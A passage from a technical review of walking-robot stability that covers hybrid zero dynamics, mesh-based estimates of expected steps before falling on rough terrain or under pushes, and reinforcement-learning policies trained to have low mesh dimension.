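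The formula also explains why the robot keeps a steady speed. Each landing removes a fixed share of ζ and each swing adds a fixed amount, so a robot that is too fast loses more than it gains. Grizzle and Chevallereau call it surprising that the choice of virtual constraints hardly affects this. Any set that produces the same gait gives the same δ, although two sets may differ in how large a disturbance the robot survives. A gait that kept the centre of mass at a constant height, as in the linear inverted pendulum model common in humanoid control, would have δ = 1 and would not correct its speed this way.

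### What the proof leaves open

The theorem applies to known ground. On uneven ground the foot lands earlier or later than planned, at a value of θ that the impact condition was not designed for, and the robot begins the next step away from the surface. If the ground is lower than expected, the clock runs past 1, beyond the part of the curve the designer planned for. The feedback may bring the robot back, but the theorem does not give the size of disturbance it can correct.

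Feedback also acts directly only on the joints with motors. *Optimization and Robustness of Dynamic Biped Robots*, a dissertation on HZD gaits, describes them as susceptible to velocity errors after a push moves the robot off its repeating motion. To address this, it optimises the coupling between the motorised joints and the unactuated motion, so that the motors have more influence over that motion. The strength of this coupling correlated strongly with robustness.

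The simple test is also largely confined to robots that cannot fall sideways. A three-dimensional robot on point feet has at least two unactuated directions, so its surface has four or more dimensions, and the map from step to step has no closed formula, though it can be computed numerically. In that case stability also depends on the choice of virtual constraints. Grizzle and Chevallereau cite a repeating motion that is stable under one choice and unstable under another. Feet do not remove the difficulty altogether, because most humanoids easily roll forward onto the toe or sideways onto the edge of the foot, where the ankle motor no longer controls the rotation.

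Roboticists can prove more than local stability. They have certified gaits of a simulated seven-link biped against uneven ground up to a fixed bound. But slopes that follow a bell curve will eventually exceed any such bound, so it also matters how many steps the robot can take before falling.

### Expected steps on rough ground

In *Meshing hybrid zero dynamics for rough terrain walking*, Saglam and Byl (2015) applied the mesh method to HZD controllers that provide exponentially stable walking on a constant slope. They estimated the expected number of steps before failure on rough terrain, then let the robot switch between several of these controllers, with or without a view of the ground ahead. In the abstract, they report the gain as "10 thousand steps compared to 10". Evidently, a controller that is stable on a constant slope can still fail after about ten steps on rough terrain.

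Their robustness paper of the same year describes a version of the analysis for plain HZD. The ground between one foothold and the next is a ramp whose slope is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero. The mesh covers slopes from −20° to 20°. A robot counts as failing if any part other than a foot touches the ground, a foot slips, or the swinging foot lands before passing the standing one. This definition is strict, since a robot can slip without falling.

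Saglam and Byl compared two controllers designed for the usual goals with a third designed to keep walking on varying slopes. They designed the first to walk at 0.8 metres per second on flat ground with as little energy as possible, and the second to use the least energy per distance at any speed. HZD theory prescribes the curves but not the feedback gains, so for both they picked K_P = 100 and K_D = 10, which work on flat ground. For the third, they used a search algorithm to adjust all 22 numbers, the 20 free coefficients and the two gains, to maximise the expected number of steps when the slope had a standard deviation of 1°.

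The search changed the hip angles at the start and end of a step by less than one degree, but it tripled K_D to 30 and raised K_P to 169. With the original gains, the joint errors oscillate and about 8 per cent of their size is left after half a second, whereas the new gains make them die away faster and without oscillating. The search seems to have kept much of the gait's posture and made the robot return to it more quickly, though some mid-step coefficients changed by several degrees.

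In the thesis, Saglam modified the controller itself. The *extended* HZD controller plans the joint angles up to a clock reading of 1.4, so that the robot still has targets when its foot lands late. It has 32 free coefficients and uses a different kind of feedback, sliding mode control, which in theory removes the errors in a finite time. Saglam tuned three controllers for the longest expected walk: extended HZD, plain HZD and one with piecewise constant targets. The extended version did best on rough ground.

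How long the extended controllers kept walking depended on what they were tuned for. On slopes with a standard deviation of 5°, those tuned for speed or energy efficiency on flat ground lasted less than 1.5 steps on average. The one tuned for steps before failure lasted about 10,000 steps, but it was slow, at 0.46 metres per second. When Saglam tuned for speed and efficiency but required at least 100 expected steps, the resulting gait reached 0.7 metres per second and used about 13 per cent less energy for the same distance.

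To check whether these figures depended on the mesh, Saglam computed them at three resolutions, with 372, 5,470 and 77,329 states. The curves of expected steps against roughness were indistinguishable, and at the four roughest settings they also agreed with the average of 10,000 direct simulations. The mesh grew faster than the theory might suggest. The finest mesh has 14 times as many states as the middle one, with half the distance threshold and half the spacing between slopes. Halving the threshold on a flat surface would only have made the points four times as numerous. Part of the excess probably comes from Saglam's shortcut of comparing states only within the same slope, and part from joint errors remaining at touchdown.

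Saglam also compared the tuned controller with one that Hongkai Dai and Russ Tedrake published in 2013 for the same robot model. Their controller minimises how far uneven ground pushes the robot from its planned motion. It took about 20 steps on average when slopes were spread evenly between −2° and 2°, while Saglam's took about 78 when they were spread between −17.5° and 17.5°.

Such comparisons depend on the shape of the terrain distribution as well as its width. Saglam imagines a robot that never falls while every slope is within 14° but falls after two steeper ones in a row. If slopes are spread evenly up to 12.5° either way, it walks forever. If they reach 15°, one slope in 15 is too steep, and two in a row occur about once in 225 steps. On bell-curve terrain, the same robot's performance would decline gradually as the distribution widens, because very steep slopes are always possible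 and become more common.

### Switching between gaits

A robot can use different gaits on different slopes. Saglam tuned five extended HZD controllers for terrain with mean slopes of −10°, −5°, 0°, 5° and 10°, and built a mesh of 59,804 states that records where each controller takes the robot. Because the HZD structure handles the motion within a step, the switching rule only has to choose one of the five controllers at each step.

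The most obvious rule is to use the controller tuned for the mean slope closest to the next slope. It performed surprisingly badly. The rule ignores the robot's state, and presumably the robot often began a step far from a posture suited to its new controller. A genetic algorithm found a better rule based on the slope alone, but it keeps the level-ground controller for every slope between −17.5° and 24.5°. On terrain whose slopes average 0° with a standard deviation of 5°, this rule would change gait only about once in 4,000 steps, and the improvement was small.

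A rule that used the robot's state but not the next slope did much better, and one that used both did better still. Saglam found these rules with value iteration, which uses the mesh to calculate the choice with the best long-term prospects in each state. The comparison suggests that information about the next slope is useful mainly when combined with the robot's posture and speed.

With the first versions of the rule, an error of a few degrees in the perceived slope could make the sighted robot do worse than the level-ground controller alone. Saglam therefore assumed errors in the slope while computing the rule. The improved rule still did poorly when Saglam tested it on a finer mesh with 199,358 states, because it relied on the robot being exactly at a mesh point. The final rule also allows for the robot being in a state near the one it appears to be in.

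On slopes with a standard deviation of 3.5°, the best single controller had an expected walk of 14 million steps. This rule raised that to 1.8 billion when the perceived slope had an error of 1°, and improved it about tenfold when the error was 5°. Both gains are smaller than the thousandfold gain in the earlier abstract, perhaps because each of the thesis's controllers was already tuned for rough ground, so switching between them could add less.

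Saglam checked the final rule with 10,000 direct simulations at each of four levels of roughness:

| Standard deviation of slope | Expected steps from the mesh | Average steps in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 7° | 637.4 | 633.2 |
| 8° | 167.9 | 171.4 |
| 9° | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| 10° | 34.0 | 35.2 |

The largest difference is about 3.5 per cent. It occurs where walks are shortest, because the starting state, which the mesh formula averages out, has the most influence there. The figure of 1.8 billion has not been checked this way, since even one typical run would take longer than all the runs in the table together.

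Switching can also save energy. Saglam gave the robot two controllers, the slow, robust one and the faster, more efficient one, and penalised energy use when computing the switching rule. The robot then lasted as long as with the robust controller and used almost as little energy as with the efficient one. This calculation ignored sensing and mesh errors, so it shows what is possible under ideal conditions.

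### Where a neural network fits in

Saglam and Byl tune their controller with a method close to the random search that Mania and colleagues used. But their method adjusts joint angles and feedback gains, and it scores each controller by the expected number of steps. The resulting controller contains no neural network, and an engineer can plot its whole plan for a step as four curves.

A network can replace different parts of such a controller, and how much of the analysis still applies depends on which part it replaces. For instance, it could generate the curves h_d(θ) in place of the polynomials. The theory only requires curves that can be differentiated twice and that satisfy the impact condition, so δ and W could be calculated as before. A network with θ as its only input is also easy to understand, because a plot of its four outputs against θ shows everything it can do.

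The stability argument changes if a network sets new coefficients at every step, for example to correct the robot's speed. The virtual constraints still confine the motion to a surface within each step, but at touchdown the robot must move to another surface. The impact condition must therefore hold for every pair of consecutive surfaces that the network might produce. Otherwise, each change of coefficients leaves an error for the feedback to remove.

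Suppose that the transitions do work and that the network bases its choice on ζ alone. The map from step to step then becomes

ζₙ₊₁ = δ(ζₙ)²ζₙ + W(ζₙ)

Because δ and W now vary with the network's choice, the graph of this map is no longer a straight line, and its slope at the repeating gait determines whether the gait is stable. The network could make a stable gait unstable by correcting the speed too strongly. But the map still has a single variable, so an engineer could plot it, or mesh it with a few hundred points as Byl and Tedrake did for the rimless wheel. The engineer still could not tell why the network selects one set of coefficients over another. If the rule were computed on a mesh instead, the engineer could justify each choice by the expected number of steps after it.

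Learning can also help to find the surface. Roboticists have combined trajectory optimisation with machine learning to obtain a low-dimensional model that converges to a walking gait. They then embed it in the full model so that the gait is locally exponentially stable there too, and have tried the method on a three-dimensional Atrias-series robot. This may avoid the difficulty of choosing virtual constraints by hand for robots that can fall sideways. The stability guarantee again covers only small disturbances, and recovery from a large one depends on how well the learned functions fit states far from the gait.

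A controller keeps the least HZD structure when a network adds its own torques to those of the feedback. The tracking errors then no longer follow the equation of a damped spring, and the network may push the joints away from their planned curves whenever this raises its reward. The robot may still stay near some low-dimensional surface, but we have to look for that surface in its recorded motion, as we would for a network with no HZD structure.

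## What has meshing shown about walkers trained by deep reinforcement learning?

The design of an ordinary neural network does not limit how much of the state space a robot's motion fills. If the five-link biped's motion under a learned policy spread over all 14 dimensions, nobody could build its mesh. Talele and Byl expected the motion to stay in a much smaller region, and tested this by meshing two policies, one trained on undisturbed walking and one trained under random pushes. Talele's thesis also describes the study, with some additional detail.

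### The contraction hypothesis

Talele and Byl reason that even a long training run visits only a minute fraction of a 14-dimensional state space, so in most states the training algorithm has never tried any action. If the robot still walks for a long time, the policy presumably keeps bringing it back to states like those it met in training. They call this effect *contraction* and suggest that it also simplifies the policy's task, since the policy needs good actions only in the region to which the motion returns.

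The argument is plausible but has gaps. A network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it may act sensibly in states that training never reached. A region can also be small without being low-dimensional, since a small ball in a 14-dimensional space still has 14 dimensions. The argument mainly supports the claim that the motion stays bounded. Measurements are needed to determine whether it also settles onto something like a surface.

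Later theoretical work offers some support. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris proved in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) that the states a learning robot reaches shortly after a given starting state concentrate near a surface of at most 2d + 1 dimensions, where d is the number of separate motor commands. Each command contributes two directions, one for its immediate effect and one for a second-order change, and motion without any command adds one more. The limit would be nine for a biped with four motors. The estimated numbers of dimensions for four robots simulated in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Talele and Byl also used, were below their limits.

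The theorem assumes smooth dynamics without random events and a simplified, very wide network. It covers only short stretches of motion and applies whether or not the robot walks well. It makes low-dimensional motion less surprising but does not confirm that good walking requires contraction.

### A gait that never repeats

For each training condition, Talele and Byl trained several policies and kept the one with the highest final reward. During training, the network outputs a probability distribution over torques, and the algorithm samples from it to try new actions. For the analysis, Talele and Byl always applied the most likely torques, so the policy itself added no randomness.

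Both selected policies limp, so a left step differs from a right one. Talele and Byl therefore recorded the state only when the left foot landed, once per full cycle of two steps. Their MFPTs are therefore measured in cycles, although they sometimes write "steps".

Talele and Byl first let the policy trained without pushes walk undisturbed for 250 cycles. The 250 recorded states would have coincided if the gait had repeated exactly every cycle, or formed three clusters if it had repeated every three cycles. They found no such pattern, but the robot did not fall and its states stayed within a bounded region. When they merged neighbouring states, 64 mesh points were enough to represent all 250.

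The states in the region also varied little in most directions. Each state was made up of 13 numbers, but three directions accounted for 94 per cent of the variance under principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Plotted along those three directions, the states lay near a curved two-dimensional sheet. The remaining 6 per cent of the variance may still be important, because a small difference in posture at landing can have a large effect.

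Talele and Byl describe this gait as chaotic. In a chaotic system, two motions that start almost identically soon become very different, even though no chance is involved. They inferred chaos from the lack of a visible cycle and did not measure how fast nearby motions separate. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did measure this for other simulated walkers. If δ₀ is a small initial difference between two states, the difference after t time steps is roughly

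|δₜ| ≈ |δ₀| e^(λt)

where λ is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*. A positive λ means that the difference grows. The walker has one such exponent for each of its 18 state numbers, and if their sum is negative, any small volume of starting states shrinks overall while it stretches in some directions. The motion then stays confined to part of the space but never settles down.

Young and Pugeault found this combination in policies from three learning algorithms, with three training runs each, whether the task was to stand, walk or run. With one of the algorithms, the walking policy had an exponent of about 0.16 per time step, so a small difference doubled roughly every four steps. With no motor commands, the largest exponent was zero, so the chaos came from the policies' control of the walker. However, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural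 Policies*, found that policies with an internal memory settled into stable loops in mazes and video games, where each episode restarts the task.

Talele and Byl use "contraction" to mean that motions converge towards a region, which is compatible with chaos. Neighbouring motions can still move apart inside that region, as long as they keep folding back.

The mesh procedure could not have revealed the chaos by itself. Without pushes, each mesh point leads to exactly one next point. Because the mesh has finitely many points, the robot must eventually return to one it has already visited and then repeat the same loop forever. Rounding every state to its nearest mesh point therefore turns a chaotic gait into a periodic one, so the recorded walk is better evidence of chaos. For such a gait, one should not expect a mesh to predict the robot's state after many cycles, but it can provide an average,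 such as the expected time before a fall.

### What practice with pushes changed

The push-trained policy was also trained on flat ground, with the same reward formula. Every 0.008 seconds, there was a 5 per cent chance of a forward or backward push to the torso of at most 1,000 newtons, or about three pushes in a half-second cycle.

Talele and Byl applied fewer pushes in the test, at most one per cycle. Each push was 1,000 newtons, forward or backward, and started either 0.1 or 0.25 seconds into the cycle. Each of these four possible pushes had a probability of 15 per cent, which left a 40 per cent chance of no push.

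| | Unpushed policy | Push-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh points at a threshold of 0.6 | 28,757 | 857 |
| MFPT in cycles | about 32 | about 10,467 |
| Estimated mesh dimension | 4.23 | 3.25 |
| Growth of the mesh if the threshold is halved | about 19-fold | about 9.5-fold |

An MFPT of 32 cycles with a push in 60 per cent of them means that the unpushed policy fell after about 19 pushes on average. When Talele and Byl lowered the chance of a push to 20 per cent, its MFPT rose to about 117 cycles, or about 23 pushes. The push-trained policy withstood about 6,300. (The thesis refers to a different set of probabilities for the figure of 10,467, with an 80 per cent chance of no push. If that is right, the fair comparison is with 117 cycles, and the improvement is about 90-fold instead of 330-fold. The reference is probably a slip, because those probabilities belong to a set of 28 pushes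 from an earlier chapter.)

Unsurprisingly, practice with pushes also helps more lifelike models. In *Understanding the Stability of Deep Control Policies for Biped Locomotion*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2020) pushed a simulated human figure sideways as it walked. A policy trained without pushes recovered in only 3 per cent of trials at a normal walk. The same kind of policy trained with pushes did better at every strength and timing of push.

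The robot trained with pushes has a mesh about 34 times smaller than the other robot's, even though it survives pushes that would make the other fall and so might be expected to reach more states. Apparently its policy brings it back towards its usual motion, whereas the policy trained without pushes lets the robot drift through a wide range of awkward states before it falls.

The last row of the table follows from the mesh dimension, since 2^4.23 ≈ 19 and 2^3.25 ≈ 9.5. If the trend continued to a threshold of 0.3, the mesh would have about 540,000 points for the unpushed policy and 8,200 for the other. Each point needs five simulations, one for each of the four pushes and one without a push, so these meshes would take about 2.7 million and 41,000 simulated cycles, respectively.

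These dimensions are rough estimates because each comes from only three thresholds. For the unpushed policy, the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with slopes of 4.3 and 4.2 between neighbouring thresholds. For the push-trained policy, the slope is 2.6 between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6 but 3.8 between 0.6 and 0.5. A finer mesh might show that the push-trained policy's dimension is closer to the unpushed policy's than these estimates suggest. The difference in size at a threshold of 0.6 is the stronger result because it does not depend on fitting a line.

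The difference in mesh size, too, may partly reflect how Talele and Byl measured distance. They did not rescale the state, and the joints' angular velocities (in radians per second) vary far more than their angles (in radians), so whether two states count as the same mesh point depends mostly on their velocities. At a threshold of 0.6, two states with identical velocities could differ by 34 degrees in one joint and still count as the same point. A policy that moves its limbs at less varied speeds would therefore have a smaller mesh even if its postures varied just as much. Talele and Byl also ignored landings of the left foot in the first 0.3 seconds of a cycle for one policy and in the first 0.45 seconds for the other, so the two meshes use slightly different definitions of a cycle.

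In the thesis, Talele goes further and suggests a strong correlation between low dimension and robustness, based on two pairs of controllers: the two learned policies and the two sets of model-based gaits. The model-based gaits that begin with both feet on the ground had a slightly lower dimension than the others (2.95 against 3.1) and an MFPT of 497 steps instead of 103. But Talele also calls these two dimensions nearly the same and concludes that the extra robustness came mostly from the additional control available while both feet are down, so this pair adds little evidence for the correlation. Talele and Byl present the drop from 4.23 to 3.25 as an initial success, and planned to find out whether it was repeatable.

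Later work on a much more complex robot supports the more basic finding that a learned gait can occupy far fewer dimensions than the robot's state. In *HALO*, Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026) studied a learned policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose state they describe with 59 numbers. They trained an autoencoder, which uses one network to compress each state and another to reconstruct it, to represent the state at each footfall with 12 numbers. A third network predicts the next 12 numbers from the current ones. They used this small model to compute a region of starting states from which the robot should return to its gait. In simulation, the robot stayed upright from about 99.9 per cent of 2,000 states in that region, compared with about 76 per cent of states from a simple grid covering the same surroundings.

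Werner and colleagues chose the figure of 12 themselves, whereas 4.23 is a measured dimension. They also use their model for a different purpose from the mesh's, to identify the states from which the robot recovers when nothing further disturbs it. Because the model consists of neural networks, one cannot list its states and transitions as one can with a mesh.

### Twenty kinds of push

Talele and Byl then meshed the push-trained policy again with 20 different pushes, some stronger than any in its training. The mesh grew from 857 points with the earlier four pushes to 20,660. The size of a mesh therefore depends heavily on the disturbances as well as on the policy.

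Talele and Byl used the larger mesh to compare combinations of pushes. When they allowed forward pushes of 600 newtons at two different moments, each with a probability of 20 per cent per cycle, the MFPT was infinite, so no sequence of these pushes leads to a fall in this mesh. The same was true of backward pushes of 600 newtons. They then allowed all four pushes at 10 per cent each, which left the overall chance of a push unchanged, and the MFPT fell to 32,260 cycles.

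The robot can withstand any number of pushes in one direction, but some mixtures of forward and backward pushes make it fall. A forward push leaves it in a state it would not otherwise reach. It would recover from that state after another forward push, but a backward push at the wrong moment may start a sequence that ends in a fall. An engineer who tested each direction separately would have concluded that pushes of this size are harmless. Even a test with both directions could easily miss the problem, since the robot falls only once in about 13,000 pushes. The infinite values are also uncertain, because a mesh this coarse may round away a rare path to a fall.

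The timing of a push also mattered. Talele and Byl raised the probability of each push in turn to 50 per cent and left 10 per cent for the other 19 together. Some strong pushes were less dangerous than weaker ones at a different moment. They also calculated the MFPT for a robot pushed in only 2 per cent of cycles, with all allowed types of push equally likely. It was about 958,000 cycles without the four types that occur in the first 0.1 seconds after the left foot lands, and about 4,900 with them.

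The contrast is greater than it appears from these two figures, because the early pushes are rare. They make up a fifth of all pushes, so one occurs about every 250 cycles, and the robot falls after about 20 of them. When only later pushes occur, it withstands about 19,000 before falling. The obvious next step to improve this policy would be to train it with more pushes just after the left foot lands.

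Such a result is specific to one policy and one kind of push. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, pushes early in the swing of a leg were easier to survive than late ones, because the figure still had time to move its foot to a better place. Their pushes came from the side, lasted 0.2 seconds and averaged about 200 newtons. They added about five times as much momentum as Talele and Byl's pushes of 1,000 newtons, which lasted only 0.008 seconds.

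### From dangerous states to causes

The mesh also shows where falls begin. Talele and Byl marked as dangerous every state from which the robot had more than a 99 per cent chance of falling in the next cycle. For the policy trained without pushes, they plotted the mesh along the three angular velocities that varied most. The states of undisturbed walking formed one region, and pushes drove the robot out of it into the dangerous states. For the policy trained with pushes, many dangerous states appeared once they included the early pushes. One could trace the transitions back from any dangerous state to find the pushes that led there, or set off an alarm when a robot came near one.

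This explains the closed loop by identifying the pushes that make the robot fall and the states it passes through before falling, but it doesn't explain why the controller outputs any particular torque.

This mesh also doesn't show whether a better policy could have prevented a fall. In a dangerous state, the network may choose a bad action, or the robot may already be falling with no torque within its motors' limits that could save it. Better training could fix the first problem, while the second would require avoiding the state altogether. Telling the two apart requires trying other actions from the same state. Saglam did this with a mesh that recorded where each of several controllers would take the robot, but Talele and Byl's meshes each contain only one policy.

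Park and colleagues plotted where the figure put its foot after each push. The policy trained with pushes took a shorter step forward and moved its foot in the direction of the push, by an amount that depended on the push's strength and timing. People in an earlier experiment had also tended to shorten their step. In the few trials in which the policy trained without pushes recovered, its foot landed about as far forward as in an undisturbed step. These results describe a strategy that a person can recognise, which explains more than a map of falls does, but they do not show how the network computes it. Talele and Byl could have looked for a similar strategy in their mesh, since every point records a full posture at landing, but they did not report such an analysis.

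Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) look inside the network instead. In *Mind the Phase*, they say that what locomotion policies represent internally remains poorly understood. For each part of the gait cycle, they measure the number of independent directions in which a network responds to changes in its inputs. How this number varies over the cycle is associated with how smoothly the robot moves and how well the policy transfers from simulation to a real machine. A mesh leaves out this property of the function, but the property doesn't explain any single torque either.

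It is uncertain how widely Talele and Byl's findings apply. They analysed only the best policy from each training condition, and another training run might have produced a different gait with a different mesh. The simulated robot walked on flat ground and could not fall sideways, and they did not report checking the predicted MFPTs by simulating walks until the robot fell. They call their sets of pushes "toy sets" and say that practical use would need denser ones. The study does show that one can build a mesh for a neural network policy on a 14-dimensional robot and use it to distinguish a fragile policy from a sturdy one. Talele and Byl hoped to use such measurements during training to find out which rewards and disturbances make a policy contract the motion further.

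## Can a policy be trained to have a smaller mesh, and at what cost?

Talele and Byl measured the mesh dimension of policies that were already trained, while Gillen and Byl made the measurement part of training. In their 2020 paper that proposed extracting a mesh-based policy, they estimated the dimension of the robot's motion in each training run and divided the run's return by it. A policy could then score better by moving faster or by keeping to a smaller, more repetitive set of states.

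### Dividing the return by a dimension

The modified reward for a whole run is

R = (1/D) · Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The sum is the ordinary return, and D is an estimate of the mesh dimension of the states the robot visited. Halving the dimension therefore counts as much as doubling the return.

To estimate D, the program sorts the run's states into boxes with sides of 0.01 and counts the occupied boxes. It repeats the count, dividing the side by 1.5 each time, until most states have a box to themselves. Then it enlarges the boxes in the same way until a single box holds every state. D is the steepness of the log-log graph of count against box size, but the graph is straight only in the middle. It is flat where the boxes are so small that shrinking them separates no more states, and it tends to flatten again where they are very large. A single run also provides few states, so the counts are noisy.

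Gillen and Byl therefore compute two estimates. The *lower mesh dimension* is the slope of a straight line fitted to all the points, including the flat parts, and is usually too low. The *upper mesh dimension* is the steepest slope between neighbouring box sizes and is usually too high. Suppose the counts were 512, 512, 128, 32, 8, 2, 2 and 1 as the side of the boxes doubled seven times. In the middle, each doubling divides the count by four, so the upper estimate is 2, but a line fitted to all eight points gives a lower estimate of about 1.5. When Gillen and Byl fitted lines by hand to more careful measurements, the results were generally much closer to the lower estimate.

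They also guarded against runs that would score well for the wrong reasons. The estimate leaves out the first 200 of a run's 1,000 time steps, when the robot is still moving from rest into its gait. They count any D below 1 as 1 and cap D at half the number of state variables, which is 5.5 for the one-legged hopper with its 11 variables. Without the lower limit, a motionless robot would have a dimension near 0 and a very high score. The limits also stop a policy from scoring well by falling over at once, which leaves too few states for a proper estimate.

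### Augmented random search

The dimension is a property of a whole run, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit for it among individual actions. This is no obstacle for *augmented random search*, the algorithm of Mania and colleagues, because it needs only one score per run. The policy is a matrix M that turns the measured state into motor commands. Each round of training has four steps:

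1. Draw N random matrices δₖ of the same shape as M.
2. For each one, run the simulator with M + νδₖ and with M − νδₖ, where ν is a small number, and record the scores rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻.
3. Keep the b matrices δₖ for which the better of the two scores was highest.
4. Replace M with M + (α/bσ) Σ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻) δₖ, where the sum covers the b matrices kept, σ is the standard deviation of their 2b scores and α sets the size of the step.

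M therefore moves in the directions that raised the score. Gillen and Byl used N = 50 and b = 20, so each round took 100 runs.

Dividing by σ keeps the steps from growing. When Mania and colleagues trained a humanoid, the scores spread out as the policy improved, because a small change to a good policy can make the robot fall early. Without the division, the steps in round 300 would have been about a thousand times larger than at the start. The version Gillen and Byl used also rescales each measurement by its mean and standard deviation, as their box meshing does.

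The outcome depends heavily on the *seed*, the number that determines all the random choices in a training run. Mania and colleagues tried 100 seeds per task. The search succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most tasks, but only 20 per cent on Walker2d, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane.

Gillen and Byl's two 2020 papers use only linear policies, so their results do not cover deep networks. The modified reward also performed very poorly when training started from a random policy, so Gillen and Byl trained each policy for 750 rounds with the ordinary reward and then refined it for 250 rounds with the modified one.

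### Results on three simulated robots

Gillen and Byl trained policies from ten seeds each for Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, and the two-legged, horizontal-bodied HalfCheetah. They measured returns over the usual 1,000 time steps and dimensions over 10,000. The table gives the averages without and with the modified reward, where D is the lower estimate of the dimension.

| Robot | Lower mesh dimension | Upper mesh dimension | Return |
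|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.31 → 0.66 | 7.34 → 2.55 | 5,469 → 4,962 |
| Hopper | 1.62 → 1.13 | 4.68 → 3.54 | 3,461 → 2,941 |
| Walker2d (seeds that still walked) | 2.13 → 1.21 | 4.62 → 4.09 | 3,758 → 3,339 |

The return fell by about 9 per cent for HalfCheetah, 15 per cent for Hopper and 11 per cent for Walker2d. Gillen and Byl consider this loss acceptable for policies that are easier to mesh. When they used the upper estimate as D, HalfCheetah's return fell by about 19 per cent, and they found that the policies were also less robust.

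The ordinary reward produced a good hopper only about half the time, so Gillen and Byl started from hoppers trained with another reward, in which D was the *madogram*. The figures for Hopper therefore do not compare the modified reward with the ordinary one. The madogram measures how rough a motion is by comparing the average change in the state over two time steps with the average change over one. It is 1 if the change over two steps is twice as large, as in smooth motion, and 2 if the two changes are equal, as in pure noise.

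The madogram is quick to compute, and Gillen and Byl hoped it could replace the mesh dimension. Using it raised the hopper's average return from 2,063 to 3,449, but lowering the madogram had little effect on the mesh dimension. How smooth a motion is does not determine whether it repeats itself.

Gillen and Byl then disturbed the robots with pushes, or with random errors in their motor commands or measurements. They adjusted the strength of each disturbance so that about 20 per cent of runs with the comparison policies ended early, usually in a fall.

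| Robot | Errors in commands | Errors in measurements | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 24% → 5% | 20% → 2% | 21% → 3% |
| Hopper | 19% → 10% | 20% → 25% | 17% → 10% |
| Walker2d | 28% → 3% | 18% → 10% | 20% → 0% |

The failure rate fell in eight of the nine tests and rose in the other, for the hopper with errors in its measurements. If each rate came from about a hundred runs, a rise of this size could easily be chance. But the hopper also benefited least in the other two tests, and when Gillen and Byl remeasured the dimensions with a little noise, its lower estimate had not fallen (1.63 before and 1.67 after), while HalfCheetah's had still fallen from 2.38 to 1.51.

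These results suggest that repetitive gaits are sturdier, but the improvement may have other causes. Some of the walkers had stopped walking. Judging by their returns, the modified policies also probably moved more slowly, and a slower robot may be harder to topple.

### A five-step cycle and walkers that stand still

In the most extreme result, a HalfCheetah repeated its motion almost exactly every five time steps. With a box size of 0.01, the mesh for a run of 10,000 states had a separate point for every state before the last 250 rounds of training, and only five points afterwards.

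Gillen compares an ordinary gait to a signature that never quite matches the previous one. As the gait becomes more regular, the robot comes closer to retracing a single closed curve, which has dimension 1. If the motion also repeats after a whole number of time steps, the recorded states are a few separate points, which have dimension 0. HalfCheetah's average dimension could therefore fall to 0.66, even though the reward gave no credit for going below 1.

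The resulting mesh has only five states, each leading to the next. It includes no pushes or falls, so it is a poor guide to how the robot behaves when disturbed. Gillen and Byl note that such an exact cycle can exist only in a simulation without noise.

Some walkers kept their dimension low simply by learning to stand in place. Gillen and Byl write that they "forget how to walk". This happened with three of the ten seeds when D was the lower estimate and with four when it was the upper one.

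Rough arithmetic shows why Gillen and Byl's modified score favoured standing still when it used the upper estimate of mesh dimension. The published averages imply that the four walkers that stood still had a mean return of about 1,350 and an upper mesh dimension of about 1.03, so their modified score was about 1,310. By the same calculation, the original walkers would have scored about 810, and the six retrained ones that still walked about 1,080.

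Walker2d's standard reward, like the humanoid's, includes a bonus for every time step without a fall, so a robot can earn a lot of reward by standing. With the lower estimate, walking earned somewhat more reward than standing, but the policies from three seeds still stopped walking.

Some of Gillen and Byl's hoppers also stood still under the ordinary reward, but dividing the reward by the dimension strengthens the incentive to do so. An engineer who uses the divided reward has to check that the robot still does its job, because a robot that stands still can have as low a dimension as one with a tidy gait.

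### The states a hopper can reach

The modified reward concerns the states in a single undisturbed run. Analysing falls requires a mesh of every state that the robot can reach under a set of pushes. This mesh is usually much larger, and it may not shrink even if the mesh for the undisturbed run does. Gillen and Byl tested whether it shrinks in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, using the lower estimate as D.

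They trained hoppers with the ordinary and the modified reward, each with and without small random errors in the measurements and motor commands, using ten seeds for each of the four combinations. They then built meshes for 25 horizontal pushes of up to 15 newtons, forwards or backwards, each lasting 0.01 seconds at the top of a hop. The table gives the average number of mesh points.

| Training | Box size 0.4 | Box size 0.2 | Box size 0.1 |
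|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 64.9 | 289.2 | 2,975.2 |
| Ordinary reward with noise | 40.7 | 231.6 | 2,133.3 |
| Modified reward | 26.0 | 67.7 | 684.4 |
| Modified reward with noise | 15.1 | 45.1 | 297.2 |

At a box size of 0.1, the modified reward and the noise together made the mesh ten times smaller. The modified reward alone made it about four times smaller, and noise alone reduced it by less than a third. Each mesh point needs 25 simulated hops, so building the average mesh took about 7,400 hops instead of 74,000.

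These results are the best evidence that the modified reward does more than lower its own estimate. The mesh under pushes shrank even though the reward never measured the reachable states and the hoppers trained without pushes. However, the hoppers with the modified reward started from the ordinary ones and had 250 more rounds of training, so some of the reduction may come from the longer training. Training the ordinary hoppers for another 250 rounds with the ordinary reward would have shown whether it did.

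Gillen and Byl next took the hopper with the smallest mesh from each of the two groups trained with noise, and meshed both using 100 random pushes of 5 to 15 newtons in any direction within the vertical plane. The reachable states had a dimension of 3.83 with the ordinary reward and 3.16 with the modified one. Dividing the box size by ten would therefore multiply the size of the first mesh by about 6,800 and the second by about 1,400. They stopped at a box size of 0.02 for the ordinary hopper because its mesh was becoming too large, but reached 0.005 for the hopper trained with the modified reward.

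This comparison involves only one hopper of each kind, so the difference in dimension is less certain than the difference in average mesh size. It also shows that a single run gives little information about the reachable states, as the dimensions measured on undisturbed runs were only 1.38 and 1.16.

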